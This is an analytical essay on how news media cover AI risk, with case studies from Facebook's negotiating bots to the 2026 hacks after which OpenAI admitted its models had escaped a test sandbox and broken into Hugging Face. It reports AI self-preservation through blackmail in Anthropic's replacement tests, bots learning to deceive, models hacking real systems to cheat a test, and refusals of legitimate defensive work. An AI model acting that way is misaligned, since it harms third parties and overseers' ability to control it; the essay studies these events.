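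*The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, an essay that makes much the same complaint as Weiss-Blatt, says existential risk gets most of the attention. That is clearly wrong if attention means the number of articles. It could still be true of particular weeks, since an average over almost three years can hide a burst of alarm in the spring of 2023. Weiss-Blatt writes that the mood later shifted towards seeing AI as an opportunity.

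Attention could also be measured by readership. In a count of articles, a TIME cover reading "The End of Humanity" counts the same as a paragraph about a chatbot update. Weiss-Blatt reports that, according to a Guardian journalist, the paper's article on worst-case scenarios drew five times as many readers as its companion on best cases. It is fair to object that the low figure ignores readership, but Weiss-Blatt chose examples that had done well, so they do not show how many people read a typical article about extinction. Paywalls blocked many of the articles that Allaham and colleagues tried to collect, so their figures mainly describe what people can read for free.

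### Which dangers the news stresses

Reporters could write about many AI dangers besides extinction, and their choices vary by country. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 12,385 articles on AI's negative effects from six countries. It covered the same period as the larger study, and the two datasets overlap. This time GPT-4o sorted the effects into seven broad categories and did much better, scoring 0.90 against the human labels. The table gives the share of each country's articles that mentioned each of the three most common kinds of risk. An article could mention several.

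| Country | Economic, social and environmental harm | Deliberate misuse | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 37% | 31% | 20% |
| Britain | 37% | 38% | 21% |
| Australia | 35% | 39% | 21% |
| South Africa | 45% | 33% | 24% |
| India | 29% | 35% | 16% |
| Israel | 25% | 35% | 26% |

Only 9% of articles mentioned the risks of relying too much on AI or losing human agency, fewer than mentioned any other risk. Reporters, like the incident databases, seem to neglect such slow harms.

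Politics also affects which harms outlets mention. In the American part of the sample, 43% of articles from right-wing outlets mentioned deliberate misuse, compared with 36% from left-wing ones. For economic, social and environmental harm, the figures were 26% and 37%. Discrimination appeared in 36% of right-wing articles and 25% of left-wing ones, but these counts combine concerns about different victims. Right-wing outlets complained of AI systems biased against conservatives and of pictures showing America's founders as people of colour. Left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour and about a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error.

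Close reading can reveal what such counts miss. *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech* (Sakina Hansen, 2026) examines how Fox News, the largest right-wing American news outlet, has discussed AI risks since ChatGPT's launch. Hansen found that Fox mainly presented the risks as a Chinese threat to the nation, overreach by "the Left", and something for individuals to deal with. The last is a responsibility claim, and it directs attention away from the companies. Hansen openly argues for a different way of talking about AI, so a reader with other politics might classify the same broadcasts differently.

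The political divide is stronger in some places than in others. PsyPost's *Media coverage of artificial intelligence split along political lines, study finds* describes a study of 584 articles that found clear differences between conservative and progressive newspapers in South Korea. In Britain, Brennen and Nielsen found in 2018 that right-leaning outlets stressed economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination and privacy. Roe and Perkins found little sign of a split in headlines from early 2023, though headlines have less room for politics than articles do.

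### How both complaints can be right

In 2023 the Independent ran the headline "Elon Musk to launch 'TruthGPT' after warning of danger of 'annihilation'". Roe and Perkins classed it as impending danger. Under the categories of the 2018 British study, the story would have counted as news of an industry product. It supports both the complaint that coverage spreads panic and the complaint that industry has too much influence on it, because the first is about tone and the second is about who is speaking. Musk already appeared in 12% of the articles in the 2018 study, and he is famous for warnings as well as products.

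Some critics go further and say that the industry's warnings are a form of promotion. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who sees them as part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". Describing a product as frightening does make it sound powerful. But an executive who sincerely fears the technology would produce the same headlines as one who is selling it, so counting headlines can't reveal the motive behind the warnings.

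Even a single newspaper's coverage can be positive on average but alarming on particular subjects. In the American sample, 143 articles were mainly about business, and 51 of them mentioned only benefits, while 15 mentioned only risks. Another 34 were mainly about threats from AI, and none of those mentioned only benefits. There were four times as many articles about business as about threats, so the business articles affected the average far more. *From Skynet to Siri* (2018), a small study of three newspapers and a cable news network, also found that most stories were positive, but that one of the two most common frames was science running out of control.

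The studies also differ in date and in what they count. Most of the evidence for positive coverage comes from whole articles published before ChatGPT, while the strongest evidence for alarm comes from headlines published in the months after it. Editors write headlines to attract readers, and a frightening headline may sit above a fairly calm article. Researchers would have to code both the headline and the text of each article, in samples from before and after ChatGPT's launch, to tell how much of the difference is due to headlines and how much to a real change in mood.

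Newsroom economics probably encourages both faults. The Columbia Journalism Review linked "breathless" coverage of ChatGPT to falling advertising revenue, smaller newsrooms and the demand for web traffic. A reporter with an hour to write a story can rewrite a press release or quote the most dramatic warning they can find, and either is quicker than testing a company's claim. Weiss-Blatt wants reporters to ask who is issuing a warning and who funds that person's work, and Nielsen's complaint implies they should ask the same about promises.

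These counts are a poor guide to how reporters cover AI incidents. Most of the studies pool incidents with stories about product launches, share prices and homework, so their averages would barely change even if every incident story were alarmist. The two studies by Allaham and colleagues concentrate on harm, but they end in October 2024, almost two years before the break-ins of summer 2026. The best figures on who gets quoted are older still. They give reason to suspect that companies and a few familiar experts dominate the first reports of an incident, but reporters may choose their sources differently for incidents than for product launches.

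Counts of articles don't show what readers came to believe. Fast and Horvitz put "public perception" in their title and treated the New York Times as a proxy for public opinion, but they measured only what the newspaper printed. Chuan and colleagues were more careful and said they did not assume that coverage causes opinions. Even an accurate count of frightening words would not show that readers were frightened, because readers skip articles, distrust newspapers and have their own experience of chatbots. Researchers rarely study coverage and opinion together, though the British surveys on GM food and MMR are among the exceptions. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that only 3.2% had analysed news media.

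## AI incident stories from 2017 to 2025 and how the first explanations held up

It takes longer to follow one story from its first headline to what researchers and reporters later found than to count articles, but doing so can show whether the first explanation was true. Five stories about AI incidents spread around the world between 2017 and 2025. Each goes back to a paper, transcript, talk or safety report that readers can compare with the coverage.

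### Facebook's negotiating chatbots (2017)

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained chatbots at Facebook to haggle over books, hats and balls. Each bot had its own hidden values for the items, and the two could never both get a perfect score. They first trained the bots to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then used reinforcement learning, in which a system practises a task and gets a reward for good results.

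When both bots learned at once, they drifted away from English because nothing rewarded them for sticking to it. One bot wrote "balls have zero to me to me to me" and kept repeating "to me." Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explained that repeating a word five times might mean wanting five copies of an item. The team fixed the problem by letting only one bot learn at a time and mixing in more training on human dialogue. Facebook mentioned this briefly in a June blog post that was mostly about negotiation.

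By the end of July, news stories were describing a panic. The Telegraph's headline said Facebook had shut down "robots", and Quartz quoted another headline in which engineers "panic, pull plug on AI". The robotics professor Kevin Warwick told the Sun that anyone who thought this was not dangerous had "got their head in the sand". He added that military bots talking like this "could be lethal". IBTimes UK's *Facebook shuts down AI experiment* repeated his comments.

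Mike Lewis, the paper's first author, told the fact-checking site Snopes that there had been no panic and that the project was still running. His team wanted bots that could talk to people, so they stopped the runs that had drifted and changed the settings. He said that if this counted as shutting down AI, researchers did it every time they stopped a job on a computer. The headlines were therefore partly right about the shutdown but wrong about the motive. The Independent's story did note that nobody had panicked.

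Lewis's account of the experiment has held up. But the alarmed headlines left out the paper's finding that the bots had "learnt to deceive". They pretended to want an item that was worthless to them so that they could later give it up as a concession. Nobody had designed this tactic, and it is much more relevant than the garbled English to whether people can trust such systems.

The bots' deception also weakens Lewis's broader reassurance. When Snopes asked him whether it was inherently dangerous for AI systems to develop their own languages, he said no, because they always pursue goals that people gave them. The deceptive bots were pursuing such a goal too. Kahn (2026) interviewed Batra nine years later for *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*. Batra still thought the coverage had revealed more about people than about bots. But Kahn wrote that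 future agents trained mainly by reinforcement learning might well develop private ways of communicating that people would struggle to monitor. Other researchers had already seen agents invent simple languages in several experiments.

### A Google engineer and LaMDA (2022)

Blake Lemoine's job at Google included checking whether LaMDA, a system for building chatbots, produced hate speech. He came to believe that it was sentient, meaning it could feel. Tiku (2022) told his story in the Washington Post article *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*. One of LaMDA's replies to him was that being turned off "would be exactly like death for me". Google rejected his claims, put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality policy and later fired him.

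Lemoine called LaMDA "a sweet kid" and asked his colleagues to look after it. He made a very strong agency claim but hardly any severity claim, since he was not warning people that LaMDA might hurt them. Even so, a headline about a machine coming to life can easily sound like a threat.

Lemoine's evidence was poor. He disclosed in the published transcript, *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (2022), that he and a collaborator had joined several conversations together and edited their own prompts, though not LaMDA's replies. When Tiku tried the system herself and asked whether it thought of itself as a person, it answered no. Lemoine told her that LaMDA had said what she wanted to hear, a good explanation that applies equally well to his own results.

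Experts were quick to reassure the public. Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*, found that almost all of them agreed LaMDA was not sentient. Google's spokesman said there was "lots of evidence against" sentience, and the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in *Nonsense on Stilts* that LaMDA was "not even slightly" sentient. The experts then disagreed about who was responsible. The linguist Emily Bender blamed companies that hyped their models as a path to human-like intelligence. Miles Brundage of OpenAI did not think OpenAI's statements had contributed, although its chief scientist had tweeted that February that large language models "may be slightly conscious".

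Lemoine was probably wrong about LaMDA, but nobody has proved it. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) asked experts about more than 200 possible signs of consciousness and weighed the answers under 13 different views of what consciousness is. They concluded that the evidence weighed against 2024 language models being conscious, but not decisively. LaMDA was an earlier system, so the case for it is presumably no stronger. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) applies a different model to language models in general and gets a probability that they are conscious of 0.397 on an optimistic reading of the evidence and 0.005 on a sceptical one.

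Marcus's "not even slightly" was more certain than the science allowed. He also had not been able to test LaMDA, because Google had not given him access. In *The LaMDA Moment*, Pass complains that Google was in effect the only institution able to judge a claim about its own product.

The reassurance held up much worse beyond the question of sentience. Marcus wrote that neither LaMDA nor similar models were "remotely intelligent", and he doubted that they would play an important part in the future of AI. David Pfau, a researcher at Google's sister company DeepMind, predicted that people would one day find it incredible that anyone had thought language models intelligent. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than six months later, and language models became the centre of the field. Marcus did also write that making AI safe and reliable was a serious problem. But a reader who took the debunking of Lemoine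 as a judgment of the technology as a whole would have been badly misinformed about what was coming.

### Bing's chatbot and Kevin Roose (2023)

The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose had been dismissive of Lemoine. On February 14, 2023, he spent two hours talking to the new chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which ran on OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's internal name for the chatbot was Sydney. Roose described the conversation in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023) and published the transcript with it.

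He had asked the chatbot about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the mind that people repress, and urged it to be as unfiltered as possible. Its replies included "I want to be alive" and a list of destructive acts such as hacking computers. Later it said it loved him and told him to leave his wife.

Roose's column was alarming in tone but careful not to overstate Sydney's agency. He wrote that Sydney was not sentient, that it could talk about hacking but not do it, and that he had deliberately pushed it. He worried most that such systems would learn to influence people, sometimes persuading them to do harmful things, and might eventually carry out dangerous acts themselves.

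Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told the columnist that the conversation was "part of the learning process" and that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". He suggested that the chat's length and range might have contributed. The further a user teases a model "down a hallucinatory path", he said, the further it gets from reality. Mollman (2023) relayed these explanations in *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing*, two days after the column appeared.

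Within a week, reporters had found that the behaviour was not new. Fortune (2023) described a November 23, 2022 post on Microsoft's support forum in which a user in India complained that Sydney had called him "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but The Star (2023) reported that Microsoft had spent months adjusting its models to fix aggressive responses dating back to that November. A Microsoft spokesperson quoted in HotHardware's *Microsoft Sydney AI Chatbot Offers Alarming, Dark Reply* said the company had been testing Sydney in India since late 2020, using earlier models. Semafor pointed out that Microsoft had not disclosed these tests at first.

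Scott's remark about the lab may still be literally true, since it was users who ran into the problem. But readers would have assumed Microsoft was finding out along with them. His explanation also overstated the role of Roose's probing. The user in India said Sydney turned rude after he compared it to a robot called Sofia. In WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'*, another reporter said the chatbot had compared him to Hitler.

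A fuller account of the Indian tests emerged much later. According to Madhyamam's summary of a New Yorker investigation, Microsoft first denied and later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, on Bing users in India. It ran the tests without clearance from the safety board it shared with OpenAI.

Microsoft soon limited how many questions people could ask per topic and per day, so it evidently agreed with Roose that the product needed changing. His larger worries also held up, although the chatbot's declarations of love, which made his column famous, were weak evidence for them. The later cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm involved the kind of influence he feared, and in 2026 AI models did break into other companies' systems.

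### The drone that never killed its operator (2023)

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The society published a long summary, Robinson and Bridgewater's *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*. In a passage that Willison (2023) copied on his blog, the summary described a simulated test of an AI-controlled drone. The drone's task was to destroy missile sites, but a human operator had the final say. Training had rewarded the drone for destroying sites, so it attacked the operator who kept refusing permission. "It killed the operator," Hamilton said, a line quoted by DroneXL (2023) and many others.

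On June 1, The Guardian (2023) reported this as a virtual test that the US military had staged. Defence Connect's headline, *Skynet goes rogue*, was a reference to the Terminator films.

The US Air Force test in which an AI drone reportedly "killed" its operator never took place. By June 3, the Royal Aeronautical Society was saying that Colonel Hamilton "misspoke", according to a news story reprinted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI* (2023). He had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military, and he now said that the Air Force had not tested any armed AI in this way, even in a simulation. Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* corrected the site's own earlier story.

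Reporters had better reasons to believe this story than the one about Facebook's engineers. The speaker's job put him in a position to know about such a test, and a respected professional body had published his remarks. But the summary gave no date, place or name for the test, and reporters who asked about any of these might have discovered the mistake before publication.

Hamilton's correction was only partly reassuring, because he maintained that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that this was a "plausible outcome", according to a copy of the society's update in Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer*. Suppose a drone gets 10 points for each missile site it destroys, there are ten sites, and the operator forbids attacks on three of them. An obedient drone scores 70 points, while one that gets rid of the operator and destroys all ten sites scores 100. Unless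 the training penalises getting rid of the operator, the higher score favours doing so. Facebook's bots had found their bluffing tactic in a similar way.

The thought experiment leaves out most of what would determine the outcome in practice. A veto might physically block the weapon, the designers might penalise attacks on the drone's own side, or the drone might never stumble on the tactic in training. The warning is still arguable, but it became harder to make persuasively after June 3, because its best-known example had been reported as news and turned out to be imaginary.

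### Claude Opus 4 and the blackmail test (2025)

Anthropic did run the test behind the fifth story. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it published a system card, a long report on the model's abilities and risks. Willison quoted the passage that made the news. Anthropic's staff had asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and given it access to the company's emails. The emails implied that the company would soon replace the model with another AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The staff also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

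Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the new system shared its values and was more capable. It did so more often when the emails implied that the new system had different values.

The 84% blackmail rate applies only to this scenario, which Anthropic designed so that the model could do little except blackmail the engineer or accept replacement. When the model had more options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge.

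Most news outlets made clear that the company and the affair were fictional, and Fortune (2025) did so in its opening summary. The alarm came from the verbs they used to describe the model. According to Fox Business' *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it*, the model can blackmail developers and "isn't afraid to use it", although the test did not measure courage. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) also reported that Anthropic had placed the model in a higher risk category than any before it. Axios explained that this was mainly because the model might help people make biological or nuclear weapons, but a hurried reader could easily have connected the rating with the blackmail. PC Gamer was calmer, joking about unplugging everything and running for the hills and telling readers that the 84% "requires context".

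### What a contrived test can show

Sceptics argue that such a test reveals more about the people who designed it than about the model. Anthropic gave the model a motive, a secret to use and no alternatives, then prompted it to think about its goals. Language models learn from a lot of fiction, and blackmail is the obvious next step in a story about a doomed AI that discovers an affair. LaMDA and Sydney had also produced the drama that their questioners led them towards.

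In the summer of 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute criticised research on AI scheming. They compared it with 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers read too much into striking anecdotes. They wanted clearer hypotheses, proper control conditions and more caution with words that imply AI has a mind.

People who defend the tests compare them to crash tests, in which engineers drive cars into walls even though most drivers avoid walls. The aim is to find out what a system can do before it harms someone. The point about fiction is also less comforting than it sounds, because an engineer whose secret gets out is harmed even if the model was acting a part. Kahn made a similar argument about bots that appeared to be plotting on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. If bots can take real actions on people's computers, Kahn argued,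 the difference between imitating a plot and plotting "may become somewhat moot".

Anthropic's follow-up study a month later answered some of the objections and showed that the behaviour was not peculiar to Claude. In a summary reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic says that models from every major provider it tested showed at least some willingness to behave this way. In one version of the blackmail scenario, leading models from five companies blackmailed in 79% to 96% of runs, though several other models did so far less often. Telling the models not to do it made the behaviour less common but did not stop it.

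The study also looked at whether the models were playing along with an obvious test. The researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether its situation was real. It blackmailed in 55% of the runs in which it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded it was being tested. This is evidence against the idea that the models blackmail only because the setting is artificial, but it is not conclusive. The researchers did not assign the model's conclusion at random, so whatever led it to call a scenario real may also have made blackmail more likely.

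Neither study can give a rate for ordinary use, because the rate depends on how often the tested circumstances arise. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one work session in ten million gives an AI agent both a reason to blackmail someone and the means to do it. If people run a billion sessions a year, there would be 100 such occasions, and a model that blackmails 84% of the time would do it 84 times. A sceptic would be right to tell people that their own risk is minute, and so would a worrier who said that a company should expect dozens of cases. Both would be assuming that the model behaves the same way outside the test, which nobody has established.

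At the time of the follow-up, Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. A fairly close one occurred in February 2026, when an AI agent published a blog post attacking the character and motives of Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting software matplotlib, after he rejected its code. The agent used public pressure rather than threatening to reveal a secret, and outsiders could not tell how much its owner had steered it. The break-ins that followed in summer 2026 had real targets.

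These incidents make it hard to claim that models misbehave only in fiction. But they don't support the specific fear in the 2025 headlines, because nobody in them was threatening to replace the model. Anthropic itself made a strong claim about agency in its follow-up, writing that the harmful behaviour came from "deliberate strategic reasoning". The models did write out reasons for the blackmail before attempting it, but the test was not designed to show whether they had any aim that would outlast the scenario.

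### Marking the first explanations

The table shows how one alarming and one calming explanation of each story held up on the three kinds of claim. "Unsettled" includes cases where the evidence leans one way, as it does against LaMDA's sentience. Marcus is marked "wrong" on severity because of his forecast, not because LaMDA did any harm.

These marks aren't a reliable basis for an error rate, because the five stories were chosen for their fame, and the Facebook and drone stories are now famous largely because the alarm was false. Thousands of first explanations that nobody remembers or ever checked are missing. A different choice of five stories could make either the people who warned the public or the people who reassured it look much better.

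| Story | First explanation | Severity | Agency | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's chatbots | Alarming: engineers panicked and pulled the plug | Wrong | Wrong | No claim |
| | Calming: researchers changed the settings (Lewis) | Right | Right | Right |
| LaMDA | Alarming: it is a person (Lemoine) | No claim | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| | Calming: it feels nothing, and such models may not matter much (Marcus) | Wrong | Unsettled | No claim |
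| Bing's chatbot | Alarming: Microsoft's product is not ready, and chatbots may lead people into harm (Roose) | Right | Unsettled | Right |
| | Calming: a long, probing chat caused it, and this is how we learn (Scott) | Unsettled | No claim | Partly wrong |
| Air Force drone | Alarming: it killed its operator in a test | Wrong | Wrong | No claim |
| | Calming: there was no test, and the colonel misspoke | Right | No claim | Right |
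| Claude Opus 4 | Alarming: it is ready to blackmail people | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| | Calming: the contrived test says little about real use | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |

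## How experts and journalists explained the AI hacks of summer 2026

The break-ins of summer 2026 were harder to explain than the five earlier stories, because the targets were real and the developers kept revising their accounts. On July 16 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had got into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system", but the company did not know whose system it was. Five days later OpenAI (2026) admitted that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well they could hack, in a sandbox meant to keep them off the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test.

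Anthropic disclosed its three break-ins on July 30. In early August, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) said AI agents in one of its tests had tried to deceive real people. A day later, Meta said one of its models had hacked another company. OpenAI published a much fuller account on August 26. In September, Anthropic withdrew part of its first explanation, and in October it reported the false murder tip and other unintended actions on real websites.

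Commentators in July had little information beyond what OpenAI and Hugging Face had written. Readers can now compare the commentators' explanations with the later reports.

### What 34 experts told the Science Media Centres

The British and Australian Science Media Centres collected comments on the OpenAI incident. The British collection, *expert reaction to OpenAI / Hugging Face incident*, has comments from six people. The Australian collection, Scimex's *OpenAI agent hacks startup by itself* (2026), has comments from 28 people, who responded two days after OpenAI's admission.

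Neither centre summarised what its experts had said. The table below is an original count based on a single reading of each comment, so another reader might place a few speakers differently. A speaker "rejects 'rogue'" by using the word and denying that it fits. Calling the event serious means describing the incident, or the ability it revealed, as serious, worrying, a turning point or a close synonym. Blaming the company means saying that OpenAI's precautions failed or that the organisation, not the AI, is responsible. Asking for regulation means asking for rules, mandatory audits or mandatory reporting, not for better habits in the industry.

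| Claim | Britain (6 speakers) | Australia (28 speakers) | Total | Doubtful cases, not in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects "rogue" | 3 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Calls the event serious | 0 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Blames the company | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Asks for regulation | 0 | 8 | 8 | 5 |

One doubtful case is Qiang Tang of the University of Sydney, who said that whether the model went rogue was "the least interesting" question. Junade Ali, a British cybersecurity expert, isn't counted under "serious" because what he found "deeply concerning" was the safety filters that had stopped Hugging Face from using American AI models to investigate the attack.

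Twelve of the 34 speakers made none of the four claims clearly. They may still have agreed with them, since each speaker wrote a few paragraphs about whatever seemed important. Only seven clearly rejected the word "rogue", though nobody defended it. The Australian centre may have prompted objections by using the word twice in its summary.

Five of the seven who rejected "rogue" also blamed the company, compared with three of the other 27. Only one of the seven, Albert Zomaya of the University of Sydney, also explicitly called the event serious. The numbers are small, but in this group, those who objected to "rogue" were mostly commenting on who was responsible, and much less on how dangerous they thought the event was.

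Konstantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London thought the general concern was "somewhat misplaced". He called the behaviour specification gaming, in which a system meets the letter of its task in a way its makers did not want, and said the main issue was OpenAI's failure to contain its own test. Oliver Buckley of Loughborough University also denied that the model had gone rogue "in the sci-fi sense". But this attack felt different to him from earlier ones because the model had treated the internet as one more obstacle to its goal. He wanted developers to rely more on strong containment than on a model's obedience.

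Andrew Soltan, a clinical and engineering researcher at Oxford, said the hack "only happened here" because researchers had deliberately turned off the safety guardrails. He worried more about openly released models, since anyone can download them and may be able to remove their safety features. That risk is real, but in this case an open model helped the victim, Hugging Face, which turned to a Chinese one after Anthropic's models refused much of the work of fighting the attack, according to Fortune (2026).

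Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales found the development concerning but called OpenAI's language "unnecessarily alarmist". He said the AI had "just accessed information" outside the sandbox. That description was too mild, because OpenAI had already said that its models found a way to run their own code on Hugging Face's servers.

David Parry of Murdoch University called the news "potentially a very concerning report", then compared the model to a robot vacuum cleaner that runs over dog mess and spreads it across the kitchen. The comparison shows that harm doesn't require malice, but it makes the model sound much less capable than it was, because the model looked for a way into someone else's computer systems.

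Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, gave the most direct warning. He praised OpenAI for disclosing the incident and wanted the law to require such disclosures. But he thought stronger sandboxes would not fix the underlying problem, which came from how companies train models and which nobody knew how to fix properly. He also said people had caught the model because it "made no effort to hide", and that smarter models would learn to conceal what they had done.

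Daniel Card of BCS, a British professional body for computing, made the least quotable comment, but it may have held up best. He said there was too little technical detail to draw firm conclusions about what had happened or why.

Experts writing at this speed also made mistakes that a hurried reporter could have copied. Brendan Walker-Munro, a law lecturer at Southern Cross University, cited an Anthropic system that had left its sandbox in April and contacted a researcher. He did not mention that Anthropic had told the model to try to get out, an instruction Nolan (2026) described in *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*.

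The centres gave reporters limited information about the speakers' possible conflicts of interest. Buckley, Ali and Gkoutzis told the British centre they had none, but Card, Soltan and Alex Connock of Oxford's business school did not reply when it asked.

Only three of the speakers in the Australian collection declared any interests. Rebecca Johnson listed an unpaid journal role, Walker-Munro listed several posts and paid consultancies, and Noetel listed the chair of Effective Altruism Australia, part of a movement that has put a lot of money into work on AI risk. The other 25 entries read "None declared", including those for Vanessa Teague, who runs a security company, and Kai Riemer, who directs a course that teaches executives about AI. The page gives both job titles, so neither was hiding anything, but speakers who fill in the form carefully can look more partial than those who leave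 it blank.

### Who said "rogue"?

Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* attributed the claim that the agent went rogue to OpenAI's blog post. NPR's headline, *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, also attributed it to OpenAI. Walsh criticised OpenAI for writing that the AI had "escaped". Neither "rogue" nor "escaped" appears in OpenAI's statement of July 21, which the company later updated. Jacqueline Boaks, an ethicist at Curtin University, accused OpenAI of playing down its control over the model with the phrase "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system", but Hugging Face wrote that phrase before it knew that OpenAI was involved.

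The critics still had a point about the statement's emphasis. OpenAI made the models the subject of nearly every sentence about the attack and described them as "hyperfocused" and "going to extreme lengths".

Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* soon questioned the magazine's own first headline. In the article, the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward said the model had "not gone rogue" but had cheated at a task it was given. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair if it meant behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended, not that the model had malicious goals of its own. He also rejected the idea that the model had simply done as it was told, because hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to finish the task.

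Hobbhahn uses "rogue" in a familiar sense. A rogue trader at a bank is usually trying to make money, which is the job, but breaks the bank's limits to do it. Calling the trader "rogue" doesn't excuse the managers who failed to notice, so people could accept the word and still blame OpenAI. But many readers of a headline about rogue AI would probably think of a machine with a will of its own.

The experts' objections had little visible effect on the headlines. In *'Going rogue'* (Ahmed, 2026), a Fortune editor argued that such language lets companies avoid responsibility. But in early August, Gold still wrote of "AI agents going rogue" in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, and the headline of WDBO's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* mentioned "bots going rogue". Meta said a testing company had mistakenly left the model connected to the internet.

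### Alarming headlines and calmer articles

Nolan's Fortune article had "rogue" and "wake-up call" in its headline and most of its reassurance in the text, which explained that OpenAI had removed the guardrails on purpose and that the models were not pursuing a goal of their own. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge told Nolan that the models had not deviated from their assignment. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio warned that newer models increasingly break users' rules.

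ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026) appeared on August 11, after the other disclosures, and paired a worried expert with a calmer one. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety asked how a rural hospital could defend itself if Hugging Face could not. Arun Sundararajan of New York University said the hacks were "cause for concern, but not in a science fiction-y way". Both were concerned, so they disagreed less than the pairing suggested. ABC also explained that only OpenAI's models had got out of a closed test, while the others had internet access by design or by mistake. Articles that list several "rogue AI" cases together can easily obscure this distinction.

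TechRadar's *'Science fiction that happened'* promised to explain why the attack "should worry us all". Two of the people it quoted work for security companies, Arctic Wolf and NordPass. The NordPass executive recommended strong, unique passwords and other basic protections. Research on fear appeals suggests that warnings work better with effective advice. This advice was sound and also served NordPass's commercial interests, but stronger passwords at home would not have helped stop the attack on Hugging Face.

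The computer scientist and author Cal Newport took the opposite view in an essay for his readers, many of whom had emailed him about the incident. He told people outside cybersecurity that there was "not much to personally worry about". He argued that the test required getting round restrictions and breaking into servers, so the hack revealed no devious new capability. In his view, the real problem was OpenAI's sloppiness. He cited a Financial Times report that people had warned OpenAI about a possible "breakaway hacking incident" and that its staff were unsurprised when one happened.

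His essay was a useful corrective to talk of Skynet, but insiders' lack of surprise is a strange reason for the public to relax. A danger that staff foresaw and the company failed to prevent can be just as serious as an unexpected one.

### Did the "rogue" story serve OpenAI?

Some critics thought the announcement was designed to make OpenAI look good. Combs reports in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it "a masterclass in branding and marketing". She objected to OpenAI describing the affair as a partnership with Hugging Face, when Hugging Face had caught an attacker that turned out to be OpenAI. She also complained that the press was discussing rogue models instead of what the company had done.

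The security researcher Marcus Hutchins said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the statement was a PR announcement first and an admission of fault second. The media researcher Johannes Klingebiel said in the same article that the "rogue" framing shifted blame to the model, and that reporters on deadline tend to repeat a company's story. Gkoutzis had similarly complained to the British centre that OpenAI's reference to "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" advertised the unreleased model.

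These critics mostly accused OpenAI of exploiting the incident, not of staging it. Willison dismissed the stunt theory, according to TechRadar, and later events made it even less plausible. Hugging Face had already reported the attack to the police before OpenAI came forward, so OpenAI could not count on keeping its role secret. By late August, OpenAI had also paused some training and put its largest planned run of one kind of training on hold, which would be expensive for a publicity stunt.

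The charge that OpenAI's first account obscured its responsibility was better supported. In July the company wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) later dated the alert to July 19, three days after Hugging Face went public. It also disclosed that an internal team had seen agents getting unauthorised internet access in late May, and that the company's monitors for such behaviour were not running on the tests. Hutchins was right when he said in July that OpenAI wasn't watching its models closely enough.

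OpenAI had described its July findings as preliminary, so it may not yet have known about the missed warnings. But readers learned about the models' extraordinary persistence five weeks before they learned about those warnings. Gebru could accuse OpenAI of both marketing the incident and playing it down because a company can overstate its product's abilities and understate its own fault in the same announcement.

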